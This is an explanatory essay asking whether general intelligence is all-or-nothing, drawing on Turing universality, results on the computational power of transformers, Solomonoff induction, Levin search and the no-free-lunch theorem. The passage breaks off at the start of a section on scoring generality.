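# Is General Intelligence All or Nothing? The Argument from Universality

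## What it means to call intelligence all or nothing

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many unfamiliar domains. People are usually thought to have it, and much AI research aims to build machines that have it too, known as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Scholars disagree about whether general intelligence comes in degrees. On the graded view, a crow may have a little, a chimpanzee more, and a person a great deal, and an AI system could fall anywhere on the same scale. On the binary view, a system either has general intelligence or does not.

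Most abilities come in degrees, but defenders of the binary view argue that general intelligence does not, by comparing it to a property of computers. An ordinary computer can run any program, given enough memory. This property, called universality, does not seem to come in degrees. The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing and is the view's best-known defender, argues that people are "universal explainers". Some writers on AI safety use the same comparison to predict that AI will become general in a single step. How good the comparison is depends on what universality means in a computer.

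### Turing machines, repertoire and efficiency

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, it has an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and it scans one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a rule determines what the machine writes in the square, which way it moves, and which state it enters next.

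The machine can add 3 and 4, for example. We represent each number n as a row of n + 1 ones, so 3 is four ones and 4 is five ones, and put a single 0 between the two rows. The machine erases the leftmost 1, moves right until it reaches the 0, and changes the 0 to a 1. The tape now holds one unbroken row of nine ones. The machine then returns to the left end, erases one more 1 and stops, leaving eight ones, which represent 7. Four states are enough for this, besides the halting state.

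This machine can only add. Multiplication would need a different set of rules. Turing discovered that one machine, the universal machine, can simulate all the others. If its tape holds the adding machine's rules in code, followed by the numbers to add, the universal machine looks up the rule that applies, writes out what the adding machine's tape would hold after that step, and moves on to the next step. Given another machine's rules, it can multiply or sort a list of names. A system that can simulate every Turing machine is called universal, or Turing-complete.

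"Can" here means "can eventually". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) argued that one digital computer with enough storage can do the work of all of them, "considerations of speed apart". He estimated that the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned in the 1830s and never finished, would have run about a hundred times slower than the computer then working at Manchester, which was itself one of the slower machines of the time. He still considered all digital computers equivalent in a sense.

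A system's *repertoire* is the set of tasks it could do if time and memory were unlimited. Its *efficiency* depends on how much time, memory and data it needs for a task within that repertoire. The Analytical Engine and the Manchester computer have the same repertoire if memory is added as needed, but very different efficiency. Turing describes a wheel that clicks round between three positions. The wheel's repertoire is tiny, and spinning the wheel faster would not enlarge it.

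Repertoire is a large idealisation, because no physical computer has an endless tape. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, some computable functions may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. An opponent of the binary view can argue that a severe enough limit on speed and memory amounts to a limit on what a mind can think. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch* (2022), Deutsch replies that people can use technology to overcome such limits. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. This reply works for limits that extra hardware can lift, but it has little bearing on what an unaided person will manage in a lifetime.

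### Three claims in one

The phrase "all or nothing" bundles together three claims:

1. Generality has no intermediate grades. A system has it or lacks it.
2. Crossing the line changes what a system can do in kind. Systems below the line could improve for ever at their own tasks and not get there.
3. The change shows quickly in what the system achieves.

Any of these could be true while another is false. Suppose Babbage had finished the Analytical Engine. He would have crossed the line to universality with a machine that was faster than a clerk but, in Turing's judgement, not a very attractive prospect at the time. The range of tasks it could do in principle would have grown enormously, with little change in what it achieved in practice. A mind might likewise acquire the machinery of general thought and then spend a long time with too little memory or knowledge to do much with it. A slow,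 smooth record of achievement is therefore evidence against quick results, but much weaker evidence against a sharp line.

A gradual approach can also end in a change of kind. Imagine that each idea a system has leads on average to r further ideas, so that one starting idea yields 1 + r + r² + r³ and so on. With r at 0.5 the total is 2. At 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. At 1 the total has no limit. Someone watching r creep upward would see slow growth, then steep growth, then something of a different sort. If general intelligence works like this there are real grades below the line, and there is still a line. (This is only a toy, and nobody knows whether ideas breed in so tidy a fashion.)

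A sharp line between having general intelligence and lacking it may not matter much. Every whole number is either odd or even, yet 1,001 differs little from 1,000. Similarly, one system could have a mechanism for general thought that another lacks entirely, while the second performs almost as well by using a huge stock of specialised skills.

### Computers, learners and explainers

"Universal" describes three different things in this debate. A universal computer can run any program. A universal learner would learn any computable pattern, given enough data, time and memory. A universal explainer, in Deutsch's sense, can create and understand any explanation that can be understood at all.

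A system can have one kind of universality without another. A new computer is universal, but it learns nothing until someone gives it a learning program. A learner might predict the tides to the minute from old tide tables without knowing about the moon. Much of the dispute over whether intelligence is all or nothing concerns arguments that start from one kind of universality and conclude another.

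Turing's explanation of the digital computer illustrates the gap between computing something and understanding it. In 1950 a "computer" could still be a person, and Turing introduced the machine as a replacement for a clerk who has a book of fixed rules and unlimited paper, and who may not depart from the rules in any detail. Any patient adult could do the clerk's job, so in that sense people are already universal computers, if we count the pencil and paper. But the clerk doesn't need to understand the calculation. He could work through a weather forecasting program one digit at a time and never find out that it was about the weather. No theorem about Turing machines shows whether people could *understand* everything they could compute this way.

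Deutsch knows this, and told Patel that his case has two halves, one about hardware and one about software. He holds that brains are Turing-complete hardware, so only speed and memory restrict the programs they can run. It takes a separate argument to settle whether some concepts would stay beyond people's understanding however much hardware they added. He does think that people resist the rest of his case because they fail to grasp the hardware half. In *The Deutsch Files II*, he told the investor Naval Ravikant (2024) that visitors from Alpha Centauri might have faster computers with more memory than ours, but that those computers could not compute anything ours could not.

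### Descartes and Darwin

The disagreement is much older than the computer. In *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes imagined machines in the shape of animals and of people. He thought nobody could tell a machine with the organs and outward form of a monkey from a real monkey, but a machine in human form could be told from a person in two ways. First, it might cry out when someone touched it in a certain spot, but it could not arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to it. Second, however well it did some things, it would fail at others, because its parts need a particular arrangement for each particular action, whereas reason is "a universal instrument which can serve in all sorts of encounters". Descartes thought no machine could in practice have enough arrangements for all the events of life.

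Descartes then applied the same two tests to animals. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words but cannot converse, while people born deaf and mute invent their own signs. He concluded that animals do not merely have less reason than people, but "have none at all". Nor did he take an animal's superior skill at one task as evidence of reason when it was helpless at most others. He compared such an animal to a clock, which keeps better time than any person but has no mind.

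He also wrote that reason is "entirely complete in each person", and that people differ in how quickly they think, how distinctly they imagine and how much they remember. That comes close to saying that everyone has the same repertoire and that only efficiency varies.

One step of this argument assumes that a machine needs a new arrangement of parts for each new task. Turing's universal machine refutes that step, because it needs only a new program. Descartes's conversation test also no longer distinguishes people from machines, since large language models can answer questions on nearly any subject, though people still dispute whether the models have anything like reason. Neither point affects his argument about animals. He observed that the most gifted monkey or parrot cannot match the least able child in speech, and inferred that so wide a gap must be a difference in nature.

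In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin called the difference between the lowest human mind and that of the highest animal "immense", but "certainly one of degree and not of kind". He wrote that an ape might use a stone to break a nut but could not think of shaping one into a tool or solve a mathematical problem. He considered the difference one of degree mainly because memory, attention, curiosity, imitation, reason and other faculties all appear in animals, at least in an incipient form. Some powers, such as abstraction and self-consciousness, might belong to people alone, but he suspected that these were by-products of other advanced faculties, and mainly of the long use of a highly developed language.

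Darwin also asked at what age a newborn child comes to possess the power of abstraction. Nobody can say, and he thought nobody could say where that power begins on the scale of living things either. This is a good argument against a visible line but a weaker one against any line at all, since a process can pass through every intermediate stage and still reach something the earlier stages lacked, as the sum of ideas does when r reaches 1. What Darwin says about language could even fit the view that there is a threshold, if language were what carried a species across it. He would have answered that language itself shows signs of gradual evolution.

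### What each view leads one to expect

If the binary view is right, and people are the only animals above the line, every other species should have a bounded range of abilities, however brilliant it is within that range, and training should not be able to extend its abilities beyond that range. If the graded view is right, other species should have partial versions of human generality, such as some planning, some abstraction, and some transfer of lessons from one problem to another, and some species should have more of it than others. A single clever act does not settle the question. Patel described a cat that climbs onto a countertop and leaps at a door handle to open the door, having seen no other cat do so. Deutsch replied that a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest meets a pattern of trees it has never seen, and that a sufficiently sophisticated program in its genes can deal with that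 without any creativity. Both views can account for the cat, but they disagree about how wide a range of new situations an animal can handle.

On the binary view, everyone without serious brain damage can in principle learn the same ideas, and people differ only in speed, memory, interest and what they have already learned. Patel asked whether adults who cannot read a driving licence could have learned about quantum computing if their culture and choices had been different, and Deutsch said yes. A supporter of the graded view expects that some people could never learn some ideas, whatever their schooling. These views are hard to test against each other because nobody has unlimited time, and a person who could never learn something looks much like a person who would need three hundred years to learn it.

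Whether generality comes in degrees matters in practice for AI. If it does, developers should get useful systems of middling generality before anything like a human mind, and they can test safety methods on those systems while mistakes still do little harm. If it doesn't, AI systems may keep improving at particular tasks without getting any closer to general intelligence, and then reach it with little warning. Deutsch told Naval (2023), in *David Deutsch*, that once an AGI "can do the basic thing, it can do everything". What engineers learned from earlier systems might then not apply.

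The binary view alone does not settle how close AI is to the line, or how dangerous an AI beyond it would be. Deutsch said in the same conversation that AI was improving but not in the direction of AGI, and he expects an AGI to have the same range of thought as a person, with no higher kind of intelligence than ours. The safety writers who share his belief in a sharp line are far more worried, because a mind with only our range of thought could still be much faster than we are. The binary and graded views differ most plainly over a system that can do much of a scientist's work but not the rest. On the graded view, that is what a partly general mind would look like. Someone who holds the binary view has to say either that the system has no generality, or that it has already crossed the line and lacks only speed, memory or knowledge.

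## What the theory of computation proves about universal machines

Turing's proof relies on the fact that a tape can hold a machine's rules just as it can hold numbers. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) gives the example of a machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever, with a blank square after each digit. The machine has four states and one rule for each. Under the first rule, a machine in state 1 on a blank square prints 0, moves right and enters state 2. Turing wrote this rule as DADDCRDAA. A state is a D followed by as many A's as the state's number, so DA is state 1 and DAA is state 2. A symbol is a D followed by no C's for a blank, one for 0 and two for 1. R means "move right". The four rules in a row describe the whole machine, and replacing each character with a digit turns that description into a single 47-digit number.

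### How one machine runs all the others

The universal machine starts with such a description at the beginning of its tape. After the description it keeps a series of snapshots of the machine it is simulating. Each snapshot shows what that machine's tape would hold, which square it would be scanning and which state it would be in. Turing needed several pages of rules for this, but they take the universal machine through the same round again and again:

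1. It finds the latest snapshot and marks the state and the scanned symbol there.
2. It goes through the rules in the description, starting with the last, and compares the opening of each with the marked pair, letter by letter, until it finds the rule that matches.
3. It marks the rest of that rule, which gives the symbol to print, the direction to move and the next state.
4. If the rule prints a new 0 or 1, the universal machine writes down that digit as output.
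5. It writes a new snapshot at the end of the tape, with the changes that the rule requires.

In the first snapshot of the machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1, the tape is blank and the machine is in state 1. The first rule matches, so the universal machine outputs a 0. In the next snapshot, the tape has a 0 on it and the simulated machine is in state 2, one square further right.

The universal machine has a fixed number of states, yet it can simulate a machine with a million states. This works because it stores the simulated machine's state on the tape as a row of letters, which it only has to compare and copy.

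As far as anyone knows, no machine can compute anything that a universal machine can't. Turing argued that a person who calculates by a definite method can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance and be in only a limited number of states of mind, so a machine can copy every step. He conceded that such arguments are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition", since nobody can prove a theorem about everything people would naturally call computing. But the evidence is good. The logician Alonzo Church had just published a very different definition of what people can calculate, and Turing outlined a proof that the two definitions were equivalent. Later definitions have repeatedly turned out to cover the same set of functions, and nobody has found a counterexample in ninety years.

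There are some tasks a universal machine cannot do, but no other machine can do them either. Turing proved, for example, that no machine can tell, for every machine whose description it is given, whether that machine will ever print a 0.

### From one stack to two

A small addition can make a machine universal. Suppose a machine has a finite number of states and a stack, which is a pile of symbols where the machine can add or remove only the top one. To check whether a string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, the machine adds a symbol to the stack for each a and removes one for each b. If the stack runs out exactly when the string does, the numbers match.

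If we add a third batch, the machine must check for n a's, n b's and n c's. It can match the b's against the a's as before, but this empties the stack, so it has no record of n when the c's arrive. Mathematicians have proved that no machine with one stack can do this task, however many states it has.

A second stack makes the task easy. As the machine removes counters from the first stack, it puts them on the second, and then it matches the c's against those. Two stacks can also simulate a Turing machine's tape. The left-hand stack holds the symbols to the left of the scanned square, and the right-hand stack holds the scanned symbol and everything to its right, with the nearest symbols on top in both. To move right along the tape, the machine takes the top symbol off the right-hand stack and puts it on the left-hand one. If the right-hand stack is empty, the machine supplies a blank. A machine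 with two stacks can therefore compute whatever any Turing machine can, and a third stack would not let it compute anything more.

This is the sort of jump the binary view needs, but there are also grades below universality. A machine with no stack can't match a's with b's. A linear bounded automaton is a Turing machine whose tape is only as long as its input. It can check for n a's followed by n b's and n c's, which a machine with one stack can't do, but it still isn't universal. So although every machine is either universal or not, the non-universal ones differ greatly in what they can do.

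### How little universality takes

Universal machines can be very simple. Rule 110 applies to a row of cells, each black or white, that all update together in steps. A white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, and otherwise stays white. A black cell stays black unless both its neighbours are black. In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that this rule is universal. The computation is carried out by patterns that travel along the row and collide.

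Rule 110 can simulate every Turing machine only if the row starts with a repeating pattern that goes on for ever, as Dale Schuurmans explained in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023). Schuurmans, a computer scientist, wanted a simple universal system for a language model to simulate, so he chose a Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols instead. That machine is universal without an infinite starting pattern, and its complete set of rules fits in a table of 30 entries.

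A computer can also work with only one instruction. One version subtracts the number in one memory cell from the number in another, and jumps to a given point in the program if the result is zero or less. The computer has no instruction for addition, but it can add x to y using a spare cell that holds 0. It subtracts x from the spare cell, which then holds −x, and subtracts the spare cell from y, which leaves y + x. With enough memory and time, a programmer could write a chess program using only this instruction.

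Universality is easy to achieve, and this helps the binary view in one way, because a small change in a brain or an AI system could plausibly cross a similar threshold. It also makes universality less impressive, since a row of coloured cells can have it and nobody thinks the cells are intelligent.

### No physical machine is universal

A device with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ different states. Without new input, it must either stop or return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps and then repeat the same loop forever. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 128 billion bits, so the number of its possible states has more than 38 billion digits but is still finite. Strictly speaking, the laptop is therefore a finite-state machine, like a turnstile or a combination lock, and beyond some length it can't check whether a string of a's is followed by the same number of b's.

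Calling a laptop universal is a claim about its design. With more memory, the same processor can run the same programs on longer inputs, whereas a turnstile has no design that can be extended this way. Testing from outside could not establish this difference, because a large enough table of stored answers would pass any finite list of tests. We know the laptop's design is universal because we know how it works, but nobody yet knows in that much detail how a brain thinks.

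### Falling short and losing little

A programming language could require the number of repetitions in every loop to be fixed before the loop starts. A program could then repeat something 50 times, or n times if it had already computed n, but it could not repeat something "until a solution turns up". Every program in this language would eventually stop, so the language would not be universal.

The language can still add, multiply, sort, test whether a number is prime, and simulate the weather hour by hour for the next fortnight. It can do any task if it can compute in advance a limit on the number of steps required. That limit can be very large, such as 2^(2^n). Almost every function that anyone has had a practical reason to compute falls within this range.

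The standard example of a function outside it is Ackermann's. It takes two numbers, and three rules define it:

- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)
- A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))

The Ackermann function A(m, n) equals n + 2 when m is 1, 2n + 3 when m is 2, and 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3 when m is 3. When m is 4, it is a tower of powers of 2, minus 3. A(4, 1) is 65,533, and A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. For any fixed m, a program with only bounded loops can compute the function, but larger values of m need more deeply nested loops. Any single program has a fixed number of nested loops, so the function eventually grows too fast for it to compute. A program in a universal language can compute the function for every m and n, though many of the values are too long to print in practice.

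The language also can't run its own interpreter, a program that can run every program in the language. If it could, we could number all the programs and write a new one that takes a number k, runs program k on the input k, and adds 1 to the result. If we give the new program its own number as input, its output has to be 1 more than its own output, which is impossible. In a universal language the same program causes no contradiction, because it can run forever without producing an output. So no language can both have its own interpreter and guarantee that every program stops.

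A system can therefore be on the wrong side of a perfectly sharp line and lose almost nothing of practical value.

### Two counters and a very long wait

Even a very simple machine can be universal. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, proved this for a machine with just two counters. Each counter holds a whole number, and the machine can only add 1 to it, subtract 1 from it, or check whether it is 0.

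We can treat a stack as a decimal number whose last digit is the top symbol. To add a symbol, the machine multiplies the number by ten and adds the new digit. To remove one, it divides by ten, and the remainder is the removed symbol. Three registers are therefore enough to simulate two stacks, since two can hold the numbers and the third provides working space for the multiplying and dividing.

Minsky packed three registers, a, b and c, into a single number, 2ᵃ·3ᵇ·5ᶜ. One of the machine's two counters holds this number, and the other is for intermediate calculations. A number has only one factorisation into primes, so the machine can always recover all three values. It adds 1 to a by doubling the packed number, and checks whether b is 0 by testing whether the packed number is divisible by 3. The machine can compute anything computable, as long as the input is given in this code.

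Packing the registers into one number makes the machine very slow. Suppose the three registers each hold 10. The packed number is then 2¹⁰·3¹⁰·5¹⁰, or about 5.9 × 10¹⁴. To add 1 to a, the machine must repeatedly subtract 1 from the first counter and add 2 to the second until the first is empty. At a billion additions or subtractions a second, this takes about twenty days, while an ordinary computer does it in one step. A stack of five symbols, each coded as a digit from 1 to 9, is a number of at least 11,111, so the packed number would be at least 2 to the power of 11,111. That number has more than 3,300 digits, and no physical machine could count that far one at a time.

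In principle, the two-counter machine can compute anything a laptop can, however much memory the laptop has. But an engineer would choose the language with bounded loops over the two-counter machine, even though that language isn't universal.

### What one pass through a transformer can compute

Large language models use a neural network design called the transformer. The network takes in a text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, passes them through a fixed number of layers, and produces one new token. It then adds this token to the text and runs again.

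Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what mathematicians have proved about a single pass through a transformer. The usual method is to compare the transformer with a circuit of logic gates whose depth stays the same however long the input gets. If the transformer's numbers have fixed precision, it can do no more than such a circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit of this kind, if it is of reasonable size, can't even tell whether most of its inputs are 1. If the precision grows slowly with the length of the input, the circuit also needs gates that take a majority vote. Circuits with these gates can solve a larger set of problems, known as TC⁰.

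A single pass through a transformer is far from universal. Unless some widely held conjectures are wrong, one pass isn't enough to follow an arbitrary finite-state machine through a long input, or to tell whether a route connects two points in a network. Tasks like these require working one step at a time, and the transformer has only a fixed number of layers for those steps.

### More steps, more power

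Models get round this by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain of thought. The written tokens store the model's results so far. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine if it can write t tokens. The proof assumes a somewhat idealised attention mechanism (the part of a transformer that picks out relevant earlier tokens). The last row of this table comes from the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, and the rest from Merrill and Sabharwal.

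| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most what a Turing machine can do with working memory of about log n |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, and nothing that needs memory beyond a multiple of n |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n³ | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |
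| No limit | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that becomes solvable with log n steps, but n steps made a clear difference.

The simulation works even though the transformer has no tape. At each step the model outputs what the Turing machine would do, including which way it would move. To find the symbol on the current square, the model adds up the moves so far to get the position, finds the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol the machine wrote then.

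Universality appears only in the last row, after most of the useful gains. Nearly all practical algorithms run in polynomial time, so a model in the row above could run them. This pattern seems to fit the graded view better than the binary one, although the boundary at the top of the scale is sharp.

### One fixed model

These proofs have a weakness when applied to real AI systems. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that most papers claiming transformers are universal let the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) or the numerical precision grow with the task, so in effect they use a different transformer for each input length. A separate circuit for each input length could do just as much, but nobody would call any one of those circuits universal. The confusion persists in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which cites a 2021 proof as evidence that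 there is "no fundamental reason" why transformers could not keep track of a computation's state correctly.

A model with a fixed window and fixed precision is a finite-state machine, like the laptop, so it needs external memory to be universal. Schuurmans gave Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B such a memory, a list of named values. In each cycle, a simple program fetched a prompt from the memory, inserted the stored values it required, passed it to the model and saved the output. He limited this program to basic text matching so that it could not do the real computing itself. He then wrote a prompt for each state of his 15-state universal machine. There were 29 cases to check, since one state does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, and the model got all 29 right. With unlimited memory, the combined system is therefore universal.

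He also called the model's behaviour "brittle". Several other models failed, and even the one that worked could not reliably follow an "if this, then that, otherwise something else" instruction, so he had to rewrite every rule without the "otherwise". The system could in principle run any program, but it had trouble with a basic programming instruction.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, did without the external memory. When a text is too long for the model's window, their system lets the model read the beginning, adds its output to the end of the text, and moves the window forward by one symbol. The text becomes a queue that the model works through repeatedly. If the model adds one symbol at each step, the queue never grows, and the system has the power of a linear bounded automaton. If the model can sometimes add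 two, the queue can grow, and the system becomes universal, just as a machine with one stack does when it is given a second. They drew up 2,027 rules for a universal queue of this type and found a single prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly.

Cui and colleagues conclude that the power of a fixed model depends heavily on the software around it. Some coding assistants replace old text with a summary when the context window fills up. A system that relies on this alone is still a finite-state machine, so it can't check whether an arbitrarily long string reads the same backwards, or whether an arbitrarily long sum is right. If the software lets the model read and write an external memory, the system can be universal. If the software can run Python programs, the system is universal whatever the model is like, because Python is already universal.

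*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with chain of thought. One reason is that its codes for symbol positions eventually repeat. Unlimited precision doesn't fully solve the problem. In a transformer with L layers, changing one symbol in an input of length n shifts the output by at most a constant times (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹/n, which approaches zero as n grows. But changing one digit can change the answer to a sum, so on long enough inputs the model can't keep any fixed margin of confidence in the right answer. An agent made from transformers, a memory and a few simple tools doesn't have this limit.

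They also ran a test with 1,300 expressions of up to 30 operations. A model working alone had to answer in one go, though it could write out its reasoning, while the agent did one operation at a time and stored each result. At 30 operations, the agent's accuracy was 18 to 35 percentage points higher, depending on the model. On short expressions it sometimes did no better, or did worse, because each extra step was another chance to make a mistake. But the theorem is about inputs of unlimited length, and these expressions had at most 30 operations. A finite-state machine could in principle get all 1,300 right, so the experiment measured how reliably the systems compute rather than the range of what they can compute.

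By 2023, a language model that struggled with "otherwise" was already part of a universal system, and better models since then have not expanded what that system can compute. They are faster and more reliable, and they can write many more of the programs they need, but that last ability has more to do with learning than with universality. If general intelligence has an equally sharp threshold, it must be something other than the ability to run any program.

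## What the theory of learning says about universal learners

In December 2025 two of the best-known people in AI argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks the phrase refers to human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised, and that our feeling of being general is "simply an illusion". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that a general system's architecture can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described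 brains and AI foundation models (large models such as those behind chatbots) as "approximate Turing Machines".

Both men used chess as an example. LeCun said "we suck" at it because searching through many lines of play takes more speed and memory than brains have. Hassabis found it more remarkable that people invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He granted that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest player ever, doesn't play perfectly, because his memory and his time for each move are limited.

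Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors returned to the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that Carlsen is good at chess for a human but not objectively good, and that it isn't especially hard to write a program that beats him. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, but think it would hardly matter if they were, because people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, people don't notice this limit because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

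The sliver is certainly tiny. Imagine a form with 60 yes-or-no questions and a rule that accepts or rejects each completed form. There are 2⁶⁰ ways to fill in the form, so an arbitrary rule takes 2⁶⁰ bits to store, or about 144 million gigabytes, which is more than any brain could hold. But almost all such rules have no pattern, so a brain or a computer of any design could learn one only by memorising the result for each form. The size of the sliver therefore has little bearing on whether people are more general than crows.

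Hassabis said that a general system could *learn* anything computable. This claim needs a different test, because a machine that can run every program may still be unable to find the right one.

### Learning by trying every program

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a learner that considers every program. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) sets out the theory for a learner that sees 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and gives a probability for the next digit. In the simplest version, each possible program is a hypothesis about where the digits come from. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight. The learner drops a program when its output contradicts the data. The probability of a 1 is then the share of the remaining weight held by programs that print a 1 next.

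Marcus Hutter, a researcher at Google DeepMind who developed much of the later theory, gives an example in the *Marcus Hutter* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. After a hundred 1s in a row, one hypothesis is "print 1 for ever". Another is "print a hundred 1s, then a hundred 0s, and so on". Both fit the data, but the first is shorter. If the first takes 10 bits and the second takes 25, the first gets 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times the weight. The learner therefore gives a high probability to another 1, without ruling out the longer program. The full theory also includes programs that output probabilities, so the learner can learn that a coin comes up heads 60% of the time.

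If the digits come from a 100-bit program, this learner makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence is. A mistake here means giving the digit that actually comes next a probability of a half or less. All the weights together add up to at most 1, and the right program keeps its weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ throughout. Each time the learner makes a mistake, programs with at least half the remaining weight were wrong, and they drop out. The total can halve at most 100 times before it reaches the weight of the right program. Sterkenburg proves a more general version of this result.

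### No computer can learn everything computable

No computer can run Solomonoff's learner, because some programs run forever without printing another digit, and no computer can always identify which ones.

A cleverer method would not solve this. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. For any learner that a computer can run, we can construct a sequence of 0s and 1s that it never learns to predict. If the learner gives a probability above a half that the first digit is 1, we make that digit 0, and otherwise we make it 1. We choose each later digit the same way. A computer can produce this sequence, because the recipe only involves running the learner. Yet the learner never gives the correct digit a probability above a half. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* likewise proves that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence that it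 can't predict at all.

Hassabis's claim is therefore false if taken literally. If a brain is a computable system, there are computable patterns it would never learn from data, however much time and memory it had.

We produce the sequence that defeats a learner by running that learner, so producing it takes at least as much computation as the learner uses to predict it. A single computable learner can learn every pattern whose nth digit takes at most n³ steps to compute, though the learner itself needs far more than n³ steps. If we raise the limit to n⁴ or 2ⁿ, a slower learner can learn that larger set. Hassabis could make a weaker claim of this kind without losing much, because the patterns that a good learner misses may be ones that nobody ever encounters.

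But the result does weaken the comparison between minds and computers, because no fixed machine can learn every pattern in the way that one fixed machine can run every program. Any computable learner can also be improved. We can take a sequence it fails to learn and add an instruction to predict that sequence until a digit fails to match, and then return to the old method. The new learner can learn everything the old one could, plus that sequence. Computable learners therefore have no top level like the one computers reach when they become universal.

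Even Solomonoff's learner is universal only if the data come from a computable source. Sterkenburg considers this an assumption like any other. He quotes a statistician who quipped that, as far as he knew, nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

### AIXI and Levin search

Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea from predicting to acting. His theoretical agent, AIXI, receives observations and rewards from an unknown environment. Before each action, it considers every computable environment, giving more weight to those that are simpler and that better fit what has happened so far. It then works out the possible futures and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter proved that AIXI eventually performs as well as possible in any environment where a general agent could do so. The condition is needed because in some environments one wrong move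 does permanent damage, and an agent new to the environment can't know which move to avoid. No computer can run AIXI, for the same reason that none can run Solomonoff's learner.

In the 1970s the mathematician Leonid Levin found a universal method that a computer *can* run. It applies to problems where a program can check a proposed answer, such as finding the factors of a large number. The computer runs all possible programs side by side and checks whatever they output. In the version Hutter describes, the first program gets half the computer's time, the next gets half of what is left, and so on. The twentieth program gets about a millionth, so if that program could solve the problem in one second by itself, the search would need about twelve days.

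Levin's method halves a program's share of computing time for every extra bit of length. If the solution is a 100-bit program, about twelve characters of text, the search can therefore take up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as long as running that program alone. If the program alone would finish in a billionth of a second, the search could take 40 trillion years.

Levin search can check its answers, but a learner can't check tomorrow's digit today, so Putnam's argument doesn't apply here. Theorists admire the method because the factor of 2¹⁰⁰ stays the same as the problem grows. If you ignore that factor, Levin search is nearly as fast as the best possible program for factoring, even if nobody knows what that program is. In practice, the factor makes it hopelessly slow, much like the computer with two counters.

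Prior knowledge makes the search much faster. If a system already has a routine that supplies 80 of the 100 bits, it only has to find the other 20, and the factor drops from 10³⁰ to about a million. The system's repertoire is the same as before, but a search that would have taken tens of trillions of years now takes a thousandth of a second.

### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue against general intelligence by citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They conclude that nobody could build a system that is good at everything computable. In the theorem's version for learning, all learners do equally well on average over all possible tasks.

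A small case shows why. Suppose a learner has to guess the second and third digits of a three-digit sequence of 0s and 1s, and sees each digit after guessing it. There are eight possible sequences, so there are sixteen guesses in total. A learner that always expects the previous digit to repeat gets both guesses right on 000 and 111, both wrong on 010 and 101, and one right on each of the other four, for a total of eight. A learner that always expects the digit to change also gets eight, and so does every other learner, because each digit is followed by a 0 exactly as often as by a 1.

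The theorem gives every possible sequence the same weight. If all sequences really were equally likely, the past would be no guide to the future, and a thousand sunrises would be no reason to expect another. Our world isn't like that. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, replies in *what are the no free lunch theorems* that an AGI has to perform well in only one universe, and that ours has plenty of structure to exploit. The theorem allows an AGI to do well here if it does badly in universes that don't exist.

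So the theorem doesn't rule out a learner that is good at physics, law and cookery. It shows that every learner needs some assumptions about the world, such as Solomonoff's assumption that short programs are more likely than long ones. A system whose assumptions fit our world better will learn faster in it.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost nothing. This assumes that work on one task doesn't help with others, but a child who learns to count doesn't have to learn it again for money, music and cricket scores. They concede that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, though it can also hurt when they compete for capacity. They are probably right that a specialist will usually beat a generalist with the same resources. Their example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind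 system that predicts the shapes of proteins. This is a disadvantage of generality, but people routinely accept similar disadvantages.

### A score for generality

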